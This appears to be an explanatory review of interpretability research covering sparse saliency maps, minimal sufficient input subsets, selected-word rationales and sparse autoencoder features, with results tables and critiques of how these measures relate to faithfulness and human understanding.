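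The proof doesn't cover deep networks, but they show a similar effect. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, adversarial training raised the Gini index of integrated-gradient maps by 0.081 and lowered accuracy by 0.57 percentage points. Penalising large weights directly raised the index by only 0.022 and lowered accuracy more. Chalasani and colleagues infer that in deep networks the sparser maps don't necessarily come from sparser weights.

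In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) tested whether such maps are also stable and faithful. They trained networks with ordinary training, with adversarial training, and with adversarial training plus an added block that blurs the network's internal activity after an early layer. They used three image sets: Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10, and ImageNette (larger photographs). For each set, they computed maps for 1,000 images that all three networks classified correctly. The table gives the results for gradient maps.

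| Images | Training | Accuracy | Gini | Output instability | Removal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Ordinary | 89.9% | 0.54 | 11.03 | 0.22 |
| | Adversarial | 79.9% | 0.74 | 13.12 | 0.21 |
| | Adversarial, smoothed | 80.3% | 0.73 | 11.77 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 90.9% | 0.49 | 2.33 | 0.20 |
| | Adversarial | 80.5% | 0.68 | 2.55 | 0.23 |
| | Adversarial, smoothed | 80.8% | 0.67 | 2.54 | 0.24 |
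| ImageNette | Ordinary | 96.3% | 0.51 | 2.74 | 0.13 |
| | Adversarial | 70.8% | 0.53 | 2.88 | 0.13 |
| | Adversarial, smoothed | 66.6% | 0.54 | 2.77 | 0.19 |

Output instability is the largest ratio of the change in the map to the change in the network's scores among similar images that get the same label, so lower is better. By this measure, adversarial training made the maps less stable on all three sets, and smoothing recovered some of the lost stability. But adding random noise to an image changed the map less for an adversarially trained network than for an ordinary one, and smoothing reduced the change further.

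The removal score is the AOPC from the ROAD test, so higher is better. It did not closely track sparsity, as measured by the Gini index. On Fashion-MNIST, adversarial training raised the Gini index from 0.54 to 0.74 and left the removal score almost unchanged. On ImageNette, adding smoothing barely affected the index but raised the removal score from 0.13 to 0.19. For integrated gradients, adversarial training raised the removal score from 0.42 to 0.49 on CIFAR-10, but on Fashion-MNIST the score fell from 0.32 to 0.31, and then to 0.28 with smoothing. Comparing removal scores across networks is also risky, because removing any pixels, highlighted or not, may reduce one network's output faster than another's.

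Bhusal and colleagues then showed gradient maps to 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision. Each student rated maps from all three networks for 20 images from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, without knowing which network had produced each map. At the end, the students compared the three maps side by side and chose the most comprehensible.

| Judgement | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial, smoothed |
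|---|---|---|---|
| Gives enough information to understand the decision (1–5) | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Makes me trust the classification (1–5) | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| Most comprehensible | 15% | 27% | 58% |

The students clearly preferred the two sparse kinds of map to the diffuse one. They rated the smoothed maps highest, although these were about as sparse as the plain adversarial maps or slightly less so. They described the plain adversarial maps as "sharper but incomplete" and said that these missed structure around the object, while the smoothed maps matched the object better.

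The ratings rose much more than measured faithfulness did. On the two sets of images in the student study, the removal score for gradient maps never differed by more than 0.04 between networks, while trust ratings rose by a full point on a five-point scale. The two networks whose classifications the students trusted more resist attacks far better than the one they trusted least, but they make about twice as many mistakes on ordinary images. Students could not have known this from the maps, which aren't meant to show a network's accuracy. But someone who used these maps to choose a network for ordinary photographs would probably have chosen a less accurate one.

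### Changing the network or trimming the map

Adversarial training changes the network, so the new network's sparse map and the original network's diffuse map explain different computations. If the new network uses fewer pixels, a map with fewer pixels leaves out nothing important. We can't infer from this whether an existing network's map stays faithful when we delete its faint pixels.

Suppose one bright pixel adds 1 point to a network's score and a hundred faint pixels add 0.02 each. A map that shows only the bright pixel looks clean but leaves out two thirds of the score. If someone retrains the network until the faint pixels add almost nothing, the same map becomes nearly complete. Because the map looks the same in both cases, only a test on the network can show how much of the score it leaves out.

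Pruning, which removes a network's smallest weights, is another way of changing the network. In *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*, Suwal, Clifford and colleagues (2025) pruned a classifier of ImageNette photographs in stages, resetting the remaining weights to their starting values and retraining each time. Accuracy stayed between 83% and 86% even after they removed 70% of the weights. Gradient maps were sparsest at about 10% pruning and most faithful, by the ROAD test, at about 20%. The gap was wider for integrated gradients, whose maps were sparsest at about 20% pruning, when their faithfulness had hardly changed, and most faithful at 50% to 70%, when background noise had started to return.

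Heavy pruning also made the network's internal features harder to interpret. Suwal and colleagues extracted the visual patterns that mattered most for recognising parachutes. Before pruning, these were mostly brightly coloured canopies against the sky. At 70% pruning, most either mixed parachutes with unrelated textures, text and structures or had nothing to do with parachutes. The study covers only one network design and one set of images, and the researchers judged the patterns by eye, but the results suggest that a smaller network isn't necessarily easier to explain.

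### Concentrated on what?

The Gini index depends only on the sizes of the scores, not their positions. Randomly shuffling a map's pixels makes the picture meaningless but leaves the index unchanged. The index therefore can't distinguish a map that highlights a bird from one that highlights a few stray pixels in the sky.

*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) makes this point with the example of IDGI, a method that follows the same path of images as integrated gradients but divides each change in the score among the pixels in proportion to their squared gradients. Squaring exaggerates differences. If four pixels have gradients of 1, 1, 1 and 3, the Gini index is 0.25. Their squares are 1, 1, 1 and 9, which raises the index to 0.5, although the order of the pixels is the same and we have learned nothing new about the network.

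Myana and colleagues compared IDGI with other methods, including their own, ERIG, which spreads the weight more evenly unless some gradients are unusually large. IDGI had the highest Gini index on five of six networks but the lowest overlap with the object on all six. The table gives the results for one network, ResNet101. Overlap is the area shared by the map and a human outline of the object, divided by the total area they cover. The removal and insertion scores track the network's confidence as the researchers delete or reveal pixels, starting with the top ones. Lower is better for removal, and higher is better for insertion.

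| Method | Gini | Overlap with object | Removal | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.70 | 0.078 | 0.388 | 0.395 |
| IDGI | 0.83 | 0.021 | 0.321 | 0.492 |
| ERIG | 0.75 | 0.162 | 0.327 | 0.489 |

Myana and colleagues conclude that IDGI concentrates on a few large irregularities in the gradient. The low overlap is weaker evidence for this than it seems. They calculate overlap by counting the pixels above a series of thresholds, starting at 5% of the map's range. If a few pixels have very high scores, hardly any others pass the lowest threshold, so the overlap will be small even when the bright pixels all lie on the object. Overlap also measures agreement with a human outline of the object, but a network may use the background. On this network, IDGI had the best removal and insertion scores of the six methods they compared, so it apparently ranked the pixels well.

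Different measures of concentration can also give conflicting results. ERIG's maps were less concentrated than IDGI's by the Gini index, but more concentrated by entropy, which measures how evenly the weight is spread, and they compressed better as image files. Whether one heatmap is more concise than another therefore depends on the measure, as it does for other kinds of explanations.

Removal and insertion scores depend on the order of all the pixels, including those too faint to see, which is a particular limitation for sparse maps. In the four-pixel example, squaring the gradients has no effect on either score but makes three of the pixels much fainter. A reader who looks only at the bright pixels is using a shorter explanation than the one the researchers tested.

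Subhash and colleagues distinguish between short explanations that include features that don't matter and those that leave out features that do. Removing the highlighted pixels mainly tests for the first error, but making a map sparser mainly risks leaving out features that matter. To test for omissions, researchers have to decide where the highlighted region ends and check whether it is sufficient. They can use the same method to search for the smallest sufficient region.

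## The smallest part of an input that yields the same answer

Readers of a heatmap must decide which scores are high enough to matter. Other methods select a few words or pixels and discard the rest, and most look for the smallest selection that yields the same answer. People may still learn very little from that selection. In a study of film reviews, the shortest excerpts helped people no more than random words did, and image classifiers assign confident labels to scattered pixels that mean nothing to a person.

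### Selecting words during training

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained two networks together to predict the ratings in beer reviews. The first network, the generator, sets $z_t = 1$ for each word it keeps and $z_t = 0$ for the others. The second, the encoder, sees only the kept words and predicts the rating. Both learn to reduce the cost

$$\|\text{enc}(z, x) - y\|^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_t z_t + \lambda_2 \sum_t |z_t - z_{t-1}|$$

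where $x$ is the review and $y$ is the true rating. The first term is the prediction error. The second charges $\lambda_1$ for each kept word, so a word has to reduce the error by at least that much to be worth keeping. The third charges for every switch between kept and dropped words, which favours phrases. Three consecutive words in the middle of a review cost two switches, while three scattered words cost six.

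The networks were given no labels showing which words to choose. When the generator kept 14% of the words to predict the rating for a beer's appearance, 96% of those words came from sentences that human annotators had marked as being about appearance. An attention-based method scored 81%. This score measures agreement with people, so it is evidence of plausibility. The excerpt is also sufficient by design, but no term in the training objective measures whether a reader understands it. Lei and colleagues explicitly assume that a short selection is interpretable. *Self-Explaining Neural Networks for Business Process Monitoring* (2025) calls this a "widely held belief".

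### Removing features one at a time

Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, find short selections for networks that are already trained. They look for a minimal set of features that keeps the network's confidence at or above a threshold $\tau$ when average values replace, or mask, all the others. They call this a sufficient input subset. Checking every possible subset would take too long, so they use backward selection:

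1. Mask each remaining feature in turn and measure the network's confidence.
2. Permanently mask the feature whose loss matters least, and repeat until no features remain.
3. Restore the features in reverse order, starting with the last one masked, until confidence reaches $\tau$. The restored features are the first sufficient subset.
4. Mask that subset in the original input and search the rest in the same way, until what remains can't reach $\tau$.

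The search continues after confidence first falls below $\tau$ because confidence can recover as more features disappear.

*The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations* (Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2020) describes a toy model that scores a review 0.9 if it contains "very good", otherwise 0.7 if it contains "nice", otherwise 0.6 if it contains "good", and otherwise 0. A review that calls a film both "nice" and "very good" therefore scores 0.9. Backward selection first masks "nice" and the irrelevant words, since the score stays at 0.9 without them. It then masks "very", which lowers the score to 0.6, and finally "good". With a threshold of $\tau = 0.7$, the procedure restores "good" and "very" as the first subset, then finds "nice" among the remaining words. With $\tau = 0.6$, it returns "good" and "nice" as separate subsets and leaves "very" out of the explanation.

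The subset "very good" is minimal at $\tau = 0.7$ because neither word can be removed, but the subset "nice" is smaller. Backward selection guarantees only that no single feature can be removed from the subset it returns, so it may miss the smallest subset.

Carter, Mueller and colleagues applied the method to networks that predict whether a protein will bind to a DNA sequence, using 422 datasets. The selected parts of the sequences matched known binding patterns better than selections from other methods did. This compares the explanations with biology and not with the network's computation, but a network that predicts binding accurately has probably learned something close to those patterns. For beer reviews, the sentences that people had chosen were often not enough to preserve the network's answer.

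### Testing whether shorter is better

Shen, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?*, tested the preference for short excerpts directly. They built LimitedInk, a system that selects a fixed share of a review's words and classifies the review from those words alone. They took 100 film reviews that LimitedInk had classified correctly and made excerpts containing 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of each, along with excerpts of the same lengths made of randomly chosen words for comparison. The 110 participants saw only the excerpts and guessed whether each full review was positive or negative. No participant saw the same review twice, which prevented them from piecing it together from several excerpts.

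When people saw only 10% of a review, their guesses matched the model's label 61% of the time with LimitedInk's excerpts and 63% with random words. The table gives F1 scores for longer excerpts, which combine how often people were right when they guessed a label with the share of reviews with that label that they identified.

| Words shown | Negative, LimitedInk | Negative, random | Positive, LimitedInk | Positive, random |
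|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| 30% | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| 40% | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| 50% | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.79 |

Averaged over the two labels, LimitedInk's score rose by 0.065 between 20% and 30%, 0.035 in the next step and 0.01 in the last. Shen and colleagues infer that about 40% of the text gives people most of what they need. Most earlier work on these reviews used 10% to 30%.

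It is safer to say that the shortest excerpts were no better than random words, since the study doesn't show that they were worse. The significance test that Shen and colleagues report (p = 0.02) compares which labels people guessed, not how often they were right. Lost context is one likely reason the excerpts did no better. A selector that considers words separately can keep "life-affirming" and drop the "not" before it. LimitedInk takes context into account, but a very short excerpt has little room for it.

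It is also unclear how much the participants learned about the model. The model had classified all 100 reviews correctly, so participants could guess its label by judging the sentiment of the review. A good summary of the review would help them do that even if the model had relied on something else. Including reviews that the model had misclassified would have made the test stricter. The study also covers only one set of reviews and one selection method. The researchers trained a separate model for each length, so the short and long excerpts explain different models.

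### Selections that mean nothing to people

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, found that a short explanation can reveal how a network behaves without convincing people. They used backward selection to mask all but 5% of the pixels, leaving about 50, in each of CIFAR-10's small colour photographs. The networks classified these remnants almost as accurately as the full images, and were slightly more confident about them. Four people classified 100 of the remnants with 19% accuracy, compared with 10% by chance and about 94% for people who see the full images.

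Carter and colleagues call this overinterpretation, meaning that part of an image gives a network strong evidence for a class despite having no recognisable content. They also found it in larger photographs, where one network needed, on average, only 9% of an image to reach at least 90% confidence. The selected pixels for a pizza were mostly around the plate and on the table, and those for a traffic light were in the sky.

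The masked images look nothing like the training data, so the network's confidence in classifying them may be weak evidence of how it handles ordinary photographs. Carter and colleagues therefore trained new networks on the selected pixels alone. The table gives the results for ResNet18, one of three network designs they tested on CIFAR-10.

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full images | Full images | 95.2% |
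| Full images | Selected 5% | 94.8% |
| Full images | Random 5% | 10.1% |
| Selected 5% | Selected 5% | 95.0% |
| Random 5% | Random 5% | 51.3% |

The new networks did about as well as those trained on full images. So the selected pixels must carry information that generalizes to new images, and the original network's confidence was not just a malfunction on strange inputs. But some of this information may lie in the pixels' positions. The original network's prediction guided the choice of pixels, so their positions could reveal that prediction to the new network, much as a Trojan explanation encodes an answer in the positions of its highlights. The experiment doesn't separate the information in the pixels' positions from the information in their colours.

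The selections were also specific to the network that produced them. A second ResNet18, trained on the same full images from a different random start, classified the first network's selected pixels with only 26% accuracy. So these pixels are sufficient for this network when the others are masked, but it may not have relied on them in the full photograph, where other pixels could also have been sufficient.

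If anything, small subsets were a bad sign, because they were smaller for images that the networks misclassified than for those they classified correctly. When the researchers randomly removed 20% of the pixels during training and testing, the sufficient subsets grew. Accuracy on blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted images also rose by 5 to 6 percentage points, although accuracy on ordinary images fell by 1 to 3 points.

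Carter and colleagues warn that methods which favour sensible-looking selections may mislead people into thinking a network works as intended. *EXP-CAM* (Suhail, Anand and Sethi, 2025) has such a preference. It trains a small network to produce a mask for each image, with a penalty on the number of pixels the mask keeps. This penalty alone often leaves scattered specks, so the method adds another that favours smooth, connected regions. In one example, the mask kept about 5% of a photograph of a dog, mostly the dog itself, and the classifier's confidence rose from 0.26 to 0.53. The discarded background must have been lowering that confidence, so the explanation leaves out something that affected the output.

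### What replaces the rest of the input

Whether part of an input is sufficient to yield the same answer depends on what replaces the rest. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) distinguishes three tests. A researcher can set the other features to a fixed value such as zero, draw them at random, or require the same answer for every small change to them. On images of handwritten digits, subsets from backward selection passed the small-change test 98% of the time and the random-value test 91% of the time, but passed the test with zeros only 46% of the time.

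Bassan and colleagues also trained networks to give a short sufficient subset with each answer. The training cost is

$$L_{\text{pred}} + \lambda L_{\text{faith}} + \xi L_{\text{card}}$$

The first term penalises wrong answers, the second penalises a change of answer when the unselected features are replaced, and the third penalises the size of the selection. The table compares these self-explaining networks with three methods applied to ordinary networks. "Passed" is the share of selections that remained sufficient under small changes to the other pixels.

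| Method | CIFAR-10, size | CIFAR-10, passed | ImageNet, size | ImageNet, passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backward selection | 0.9% | 84.6% | 0.15% | 77.3% |
| Self-explaining network | 13.0% | 90.4% | 0.46% | 80.9% |
| Anchors | 20.9% | 86.5% | 20.3% | 88.9% |
| Gradient search | 60.7% | 92.4% | 79.0% | 90.9% |

On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the methods with larger selections passed more often. But for handwritten digits, the self-explaining network's selections were the smallest (1.4% of the pixels) and passed most often (99.3%), so short selections need not be worse. For film reviews, one self-explaining network kept 29% of the words and passed 98% of the time when a mask symbol replaced the rest. A version of Anchors kept about 1% and passed 23% of the time. Self-explanation also lowered accuracy on ImageNet by 4.7 percentage points.

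Other researchers use proofs instead of samples. The procedure in *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) starts with the whole input and tries to drop each feature in turn. It drops a feature if a verifier, a program that can prove statements about a network, proves that no allowed change to that feature and those already dropped could alter the answer. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) drops many features at once. Two features can each be dispensable while the network still needs one of them, so *FAME* calculates a limit on the features' joint effect instead of only testing them separately. For one digit classifier, its explanations averaged 114 of the image's 784 pixels, compared with 160 for an earlier method.

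Boumazouza and colleagues argue that once a proof guarantees sufficiency, a smaller explanation is strictly better. This is reasonable if sufficiency is all the reader wants, but the guarantee covers only small changes, at most 5% of the brightness range for the images of digits. If no change that small could alter the answer, the smallest sufficient subset contains no pixels, even though the network used some. Boumazouza and colleagues average their results over images for which small changes can alter the answer. For these, the explanation shows which pixels must stay fixed to keep the answer from changing, but those may not be the pixels that produced the answer.

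### One decision with many sufficient subsets

A minimal subset may not be the only one. Suppose a system outputs yes when at least 10 of its 20 inputs are on, and all 20 are on. Any 10 inputs are sufficient and no 9 are, so the decision has 184,756 equally short explanations. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) proves that the number of minimal subsets can grow in proportion to $2^n/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ inputs, even counting only the smallest ones.

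*On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) concludes that a single sufficient reason is not informative enough. It defines two useful additions, the features that appear in every such reason and the features that appear in at least one. In the example, no input appears in every reason and all 20 appear in at least one, so the reader would learn that no single input was essential.

The search method can determine which subset people see. Carter and colleagues noticed that the pixels selected for one CIFAR-10 network clustered along the bottom border of the images. The clustering came from how backward selection broke ties between pixels, and another search method gave a different pattern. Someone who saw only the first result might have concluded that the network had learned to rely on the bottom of the image.

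Showing several subsets helps, but backward selection finds only subsets that share no features. Camburu and colleagues give the review "Tastes good, refreshing" to a model that scores taste. "Tastes" with either adjective produces the same score, but because both pairs contain "Tastes", the procedure returns only one of them.

They also describe a minimal subset that leaves out something the model definitely used. The model in their example adds up scores for a beer's amazing appearance (1), good smell (0.6) and bad taste (−0.6), for a total of 1. The minimal sufficient subset is "amazing appearance", because the smell and the taste cancel out. A reader who sees only those two words won't learn that the bad taste counted against the beer.

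Training with a penalty on size can hide the alternatives completely. *Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning* (Tsui, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a server that goes down if its power supply fails, if both of its disks fail, or if one disk and the processor fail. A system rewarded for naming a sufficient cause and penalized for length will learn to name only the power supply, but someone who wants to prevent outages needs to know the other causes too. Tsui and colleagues instead reward each proposal in a batch for what it adds to the others. On logic problems with known answers, their method recovered most of the minimal sets, while methods that scored each proposal separately recovered at most a quarter. Similar alternatives exist among the components inside a network.

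### What readers assume about an excerpt

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people interpret a highlighted excerpt as if a person had chosen it for a reason, which they call social attribution. Readers may take the excerpt for a summary, chosen before the decision and containing everything that informed it, or for evidence, chosen afterwards to support the decision. Two-stage systems like the one by Lei and colleagues, in which a selector passes an excerpt to a predictor, guarantee neither. The excerpt may not be a neutral summary, because the selector may already have determined the answer. Nor is it evidence for a decision the predictor had already made, since the predictor never sees the full text.

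In one of Jacovi and Goldberg's hypothetical cases, a reviewer enjoys a film about the history of Iran but is disappointed that it is so short. The system wrongly classifies the review as negative because it associates "Iran" with negative reviews. Its developers trained the selector to imitate the reasons people give, and people avoid citing an association like that, so the selector highlights "disappointed" instead. The predictor also outputs "negative" from that word. The excerpt is therefore sufficient, and it makes the error look like an innocent misreading of the reviewer's disappointment, even though replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would have changed the answer.

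Jacovi and Goldberg propose that the system predict from the full text, select an excerpt, and then verify that the excerpt alone gives the same prediction. Developers could then accurately describe the excerpt as evidence for the decision. But if "disappointed" is enough for a negative prediction, that word alone passes the check without revealing the role of "Iran".

Developers could warn readers that other words may also have mattered, but it is hard to predict how well this would work. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) reviews studies in which people consistently misinterpreted AI explanations. It notes that researchers know less about how omissions in an explanation combine with readers' own reasoning to cause these misunderstandings.

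## Sparse autoencoders that use fewer features

An excerpt or a heatmap explains a network's decision in terms of its input. To explain it in terms of the network's internal activity, researchers need units that mean something to a reader, and single neurons rarely do. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small, separate network that rewrites this activity as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers hoped that using only a few features at a time would make the result easy to read and would also match the concepts the model uses. But if too few features are active, training rewards the SAE for blending several concepts into one feature. The blended features can still look meaningful, and the usual tests often fail to detect the blending.

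### Why neurons are hard to read

A neuron is one of the numbers that a layer computes. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so no short phrase describes them well. A common explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a language model represents each concept as a direction in the space of its activity. The model has more concepts than neurons, so the directions overlap slightly and each neuron contributes to many of them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, give the example of the word "Canada". The model's activity at that word might be a sum of directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun".

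An SAE tries to split this sum back into its parts. An encoder turns the activity $x$ into a list of feature strengths $z_j$, most of them zero. A decoder then multiplies each strength by that feature's direction $d_j$ and adds up the results, plus a constant $b$:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_j z_j d_j$$

Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to reduce

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a sparsity penalty for using features. Some SAEs have no penalty and instead keep only the strongest features, up to a fixed number. L0 is the average number of features active on each token. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. These SAEs replaced 2,304 neurons with a dictionary of 73,728 features, of which between 80 and 320 were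 active on each token, depending on the SAE.

There was a good reason to expect sparsity to produce features with one meaning each, even though the training objective doesn't measure meaning. Suppose a token contains only concept A. A feature that points along A can reproduce it alone. Two features at 45 degrees to A, one on either side, can reproduce it just as exactly, but both have to be active, so the sparsity penalty is lower for the single feature. This reasoning works when concepts mostly appear separately and enough features can be active to represent all the concepts on a token.

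### When the code is too short

Now suppose that concept A is present on every token and concept B on half of them. Their directions are perpendicular and each has length 1. The SAE has a single feature, with a direction at angle $\theta$ from A towards B, and it reproduces each token as closely as that direction allows. The average squared error is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sin^2\theta + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - \sin 2\theta)$$

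where the first part comes from tokens with A alone and the second from tokens with both. If the feature points exactly along A, the error is 0 on half of the tokens and 1 on the other half, for an average of 0.5. The minimum is at about 32 degrees, where the average error is only 0.19. This feature stands for neither concept. It reconstructs a token that contains only A as 0.72 of A plus 0.45 of B, although B is absent.

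Adding a second feature to the dictionary removes the reconstruction error, but B still has no feature of its own. If only one feature may be active on each token, the SAE can reconstruct everything perfectly with one feature for "A without B" and another for "A and B together".

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove a more general result for a simplified SAE. If some inputs contain more concepts than the SAE may use, tilting a correct feature slightly towards a concept that the code leaves out reduces the error. Training therefore moves away from the correct dictionary even if it starts there.

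They confirmed this with artificial data in which they knew the true concepts. The smallest example had five concepts, each present 40% of the time, so two were present on average. The first tended to appear with each of the others. The SAE learned all five correctly with an L0 of 2, but with an L0 of 1.8 it mixed some of the first concept into the features for the other four, even though it started from the correct solution. When they changed the data so that the first concept tended to appear without the others, the SAE mixed in a negative amount of it. They suggest that in a language model, a feature for "French poetry" might contain a meaningless negative amount of "Harry Potter".

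In a larger example with 50 concepts, 11 were present on average. An SAE with an L0 of 5 learned mixed features and had an average squared error of 2.73, while the correct features had an error of 4.88 under the same limit. Researchers often compare SAEs by their reconstruction error at a given L0, and here they would have discarded the correct features.

When L0 was too high, at 18, the SAE had more active features than it needed and also blended some concepts, but it still learned many others correctly. An L0 of 5, which was too low, affected every feature. Too high an L0 was also easier to correct during training. An SAE that began with an L0 of 20 and gradually moved to 11 learned the correct features, but one that began with an L0 of 2 never fully recovered.

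Nobody knows the true number of concepts in a real language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose measuring it indirectly, by the average similarity between the features' directions. If many features contain some of the same concept, their directions become more alike. In the artificial data, this similarity was lowest at the true L0. In SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. SAEs with roughly that L0 also did best at sparse probing, a test in which a simple classifier has to recognise a labelled concept from a handful of features. Most of the public SAEs that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked up had an L0 below 100.

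This is fairly good evidence that many SAEs use too few features, but it doesn't establish 200 as the right number. For one layer of Gemma, the similarity measure stayed almost flat over a wide range above 200, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the measure mainly for ruling out values that are clearly too low. At an L0 of 750, some features seemed to be active too often and others too rarely, so there may be no single setting that suits them all. Another limitation is that sparse probing tests for concepts that people have labelled, which may not be the ones the model uses.

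### What the code leaves out

Even a well-chosen code reproduces only part of the activity. Researchers usually measure this part by explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average. One of Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs for Gemma scored 0.85 with 160 active features, so it left out 15% of the variation.

The missing part may be more than random noise, so a reader can't safely ignore it. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cite 2024 work by Engels and colleagues that found the error may be non-linear, meaning that no sum of fixed directions would capture it. They also cite a later finding that models represent some concepts as circles instead of single directions. SAEs are designed on the assumption that concepts are directions, so an SAE may split such a concept among several features or miss part of it.

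To find out whether the missing part affects behaviour, researchers can replace the real activity with the SAE's reconstruction and let the model continue. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, compare the resulting increase in the model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token, with the increase from replacing the activity with zeros:

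$$\frac{\text{loss with reconstruction} - \text{original loss}}{\text{loss with zeros} - \text{original loss}}$$

A low ratio can make a reconstruction look better than it is. Suppose the original loss is 3.0, the reconstruction raises it to 3.3, and replacing the layer's activity with zeros raises it to 9.0. The ratio is only 5%, because zeroing the layer does so much damage. But loss is logarithmic, so a rise of 0.3 lowers the probability the model typically gives the correct next token by about a quarter, from 5.0% to 3.7%. The features would then explain a noticeably worse model than the one people use.

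### General features with gaps

The two-feature solution above, with one feature for "A without B" and another for both together, also occurs in real SAEs, where researchers call it feature absorption. It happens when one concept implies another. As *SAEBench* (2025) explains, every pig is a mammal, so an SAE that learns "pig" and "mammal except pig", rather than "pig" and "mammal", can represent a pig with one active feature instead of two.

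*A is for Absorption* (2024) demonstrates this with artificial data in which a specific concept appears only when a general one is present. The SAE's general feature stopped activating whenever the specific concept appeared, and the specific feature's direction came to include both concepts. The paper also proves that this arrangement lowers the training loss. In a language model, the word "short" might activate one feature for "starts with S" and another for "short". If the second feature's direction already includes the first-letter information, the SAE can leave the first feature inactive.

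The gaps can be hard to predict. *SAEBench* describes a "starts with S" feature that might be active on 95% of the words that start with S but inactive on an arbitrary 5%. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a feature for numbers that stops responding to dates and percentages once these have their own features. Researchers measure absorption by counting the cases that a concept's main feature misses but other features cover. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) illustrates this with a main feature that misses three cases out of ten in this way, which gives a score of 30%.

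Absorption can leave all the information in the code. Another feature still encodes that "short" starts with S. But a reader who sees that the "starts with S" feature is inactive may conclude that the model isn't representing the first letter. An ablation would seem to confirm this, since switching off an inactive feature changes nothing. The reader makes the same mistake as the loan applicant who inferred from a short explanation that savings didn't matter.

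### Comparisons with random features

If SAEs found a model's true concepts, two SAEs trained on the same activity should find the same ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. On one part of Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of about 131,000 features, the SAEs shared only 30% of their features. Each dictionary might still describe the activity reasonably well, but it can't be the complete list of concepts the model uses.

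Heap and colleagues applied the test that Adebayo and colleagues had used on heatmaps. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. In the larger models, features from the trained and random networks got similar scores on an automatic test of how well short phrases describe them. A random network has learned nothing about language, so its features must mostly reflect patterns in the text. The two sets of features still differed in a way the scores didn't reflect. Those from random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens, while those from the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider variety, as we would expect of more abstract concepts. So SAEs do seem to pick up some of what a model has learned, but a good average score isn't evidence that they have.

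Korznikov and colleagues randomized the SAE instead of the model. They gave each feature a random direction and let training turn it only slightly. These restricted SAEs scored close to ordinary ones on descriptions (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72), and a test of editing facts (0.73 against 0.72). In the editing test, researchers change features to make the model place Paris in Japan, for example, while still giving French as the language spoken there.

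These results are less surprising than they first appear, because the researchers let each direction turn by up to 37 degrees. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given concept, but turning it 37 degrees towards the concept raises their overlap to about 0.6, where 1 is a perfect match. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, explained variance fell from 0.85 to 0.58 and the editing score from 0.72–0.74 to 0.57–0.62. However, at an L0 of 225, fixed random directions and learned ones both scored 0.70 on sparse probing. This somewhat weakens Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's case for an L0 of about 200, which relies partly on sparse probing.

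A correct L0 may also not be enough for an SAE to recover the right concepts. Korznikov and colleagues created artificial activity from 3,200 concepts in 100 dimensions, with 20 concepts present on average, and gave the SAEs the right dictionary size and L0. When some concepts were much more common than others, as in real text, the SAEs explained 71% of the variance, but three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the concepts, mostly the most common ones. The fourth recovered 43%.

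This test is probably harder than real activity in that its concepts overlap more. With 20 random directions in 100 dimensions, overlap from the other concepts blurs each one by roughly 45% of its own strength, compared with about 30% for 200 directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions. But the best design recovered 99.9% of the concepts when all were equally common, so overlap alone doesn't explain the failures.

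In any dictionary of tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance. To address this problem, Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, tested which of the 512 most active features of an SAE for Pythia-70M, a very small language model, were related to whether a film review was positive or negative. The method gives each feature a synthetic partner, which has the same correlations with the other features but no connection of its own to the reviews' labels. A feature counts as a discovery only if it predicts the labels sufficiently better than its partner. With the expected share of false discoveries set at 10%, the method selected 129 features, of which about 13 should be false.

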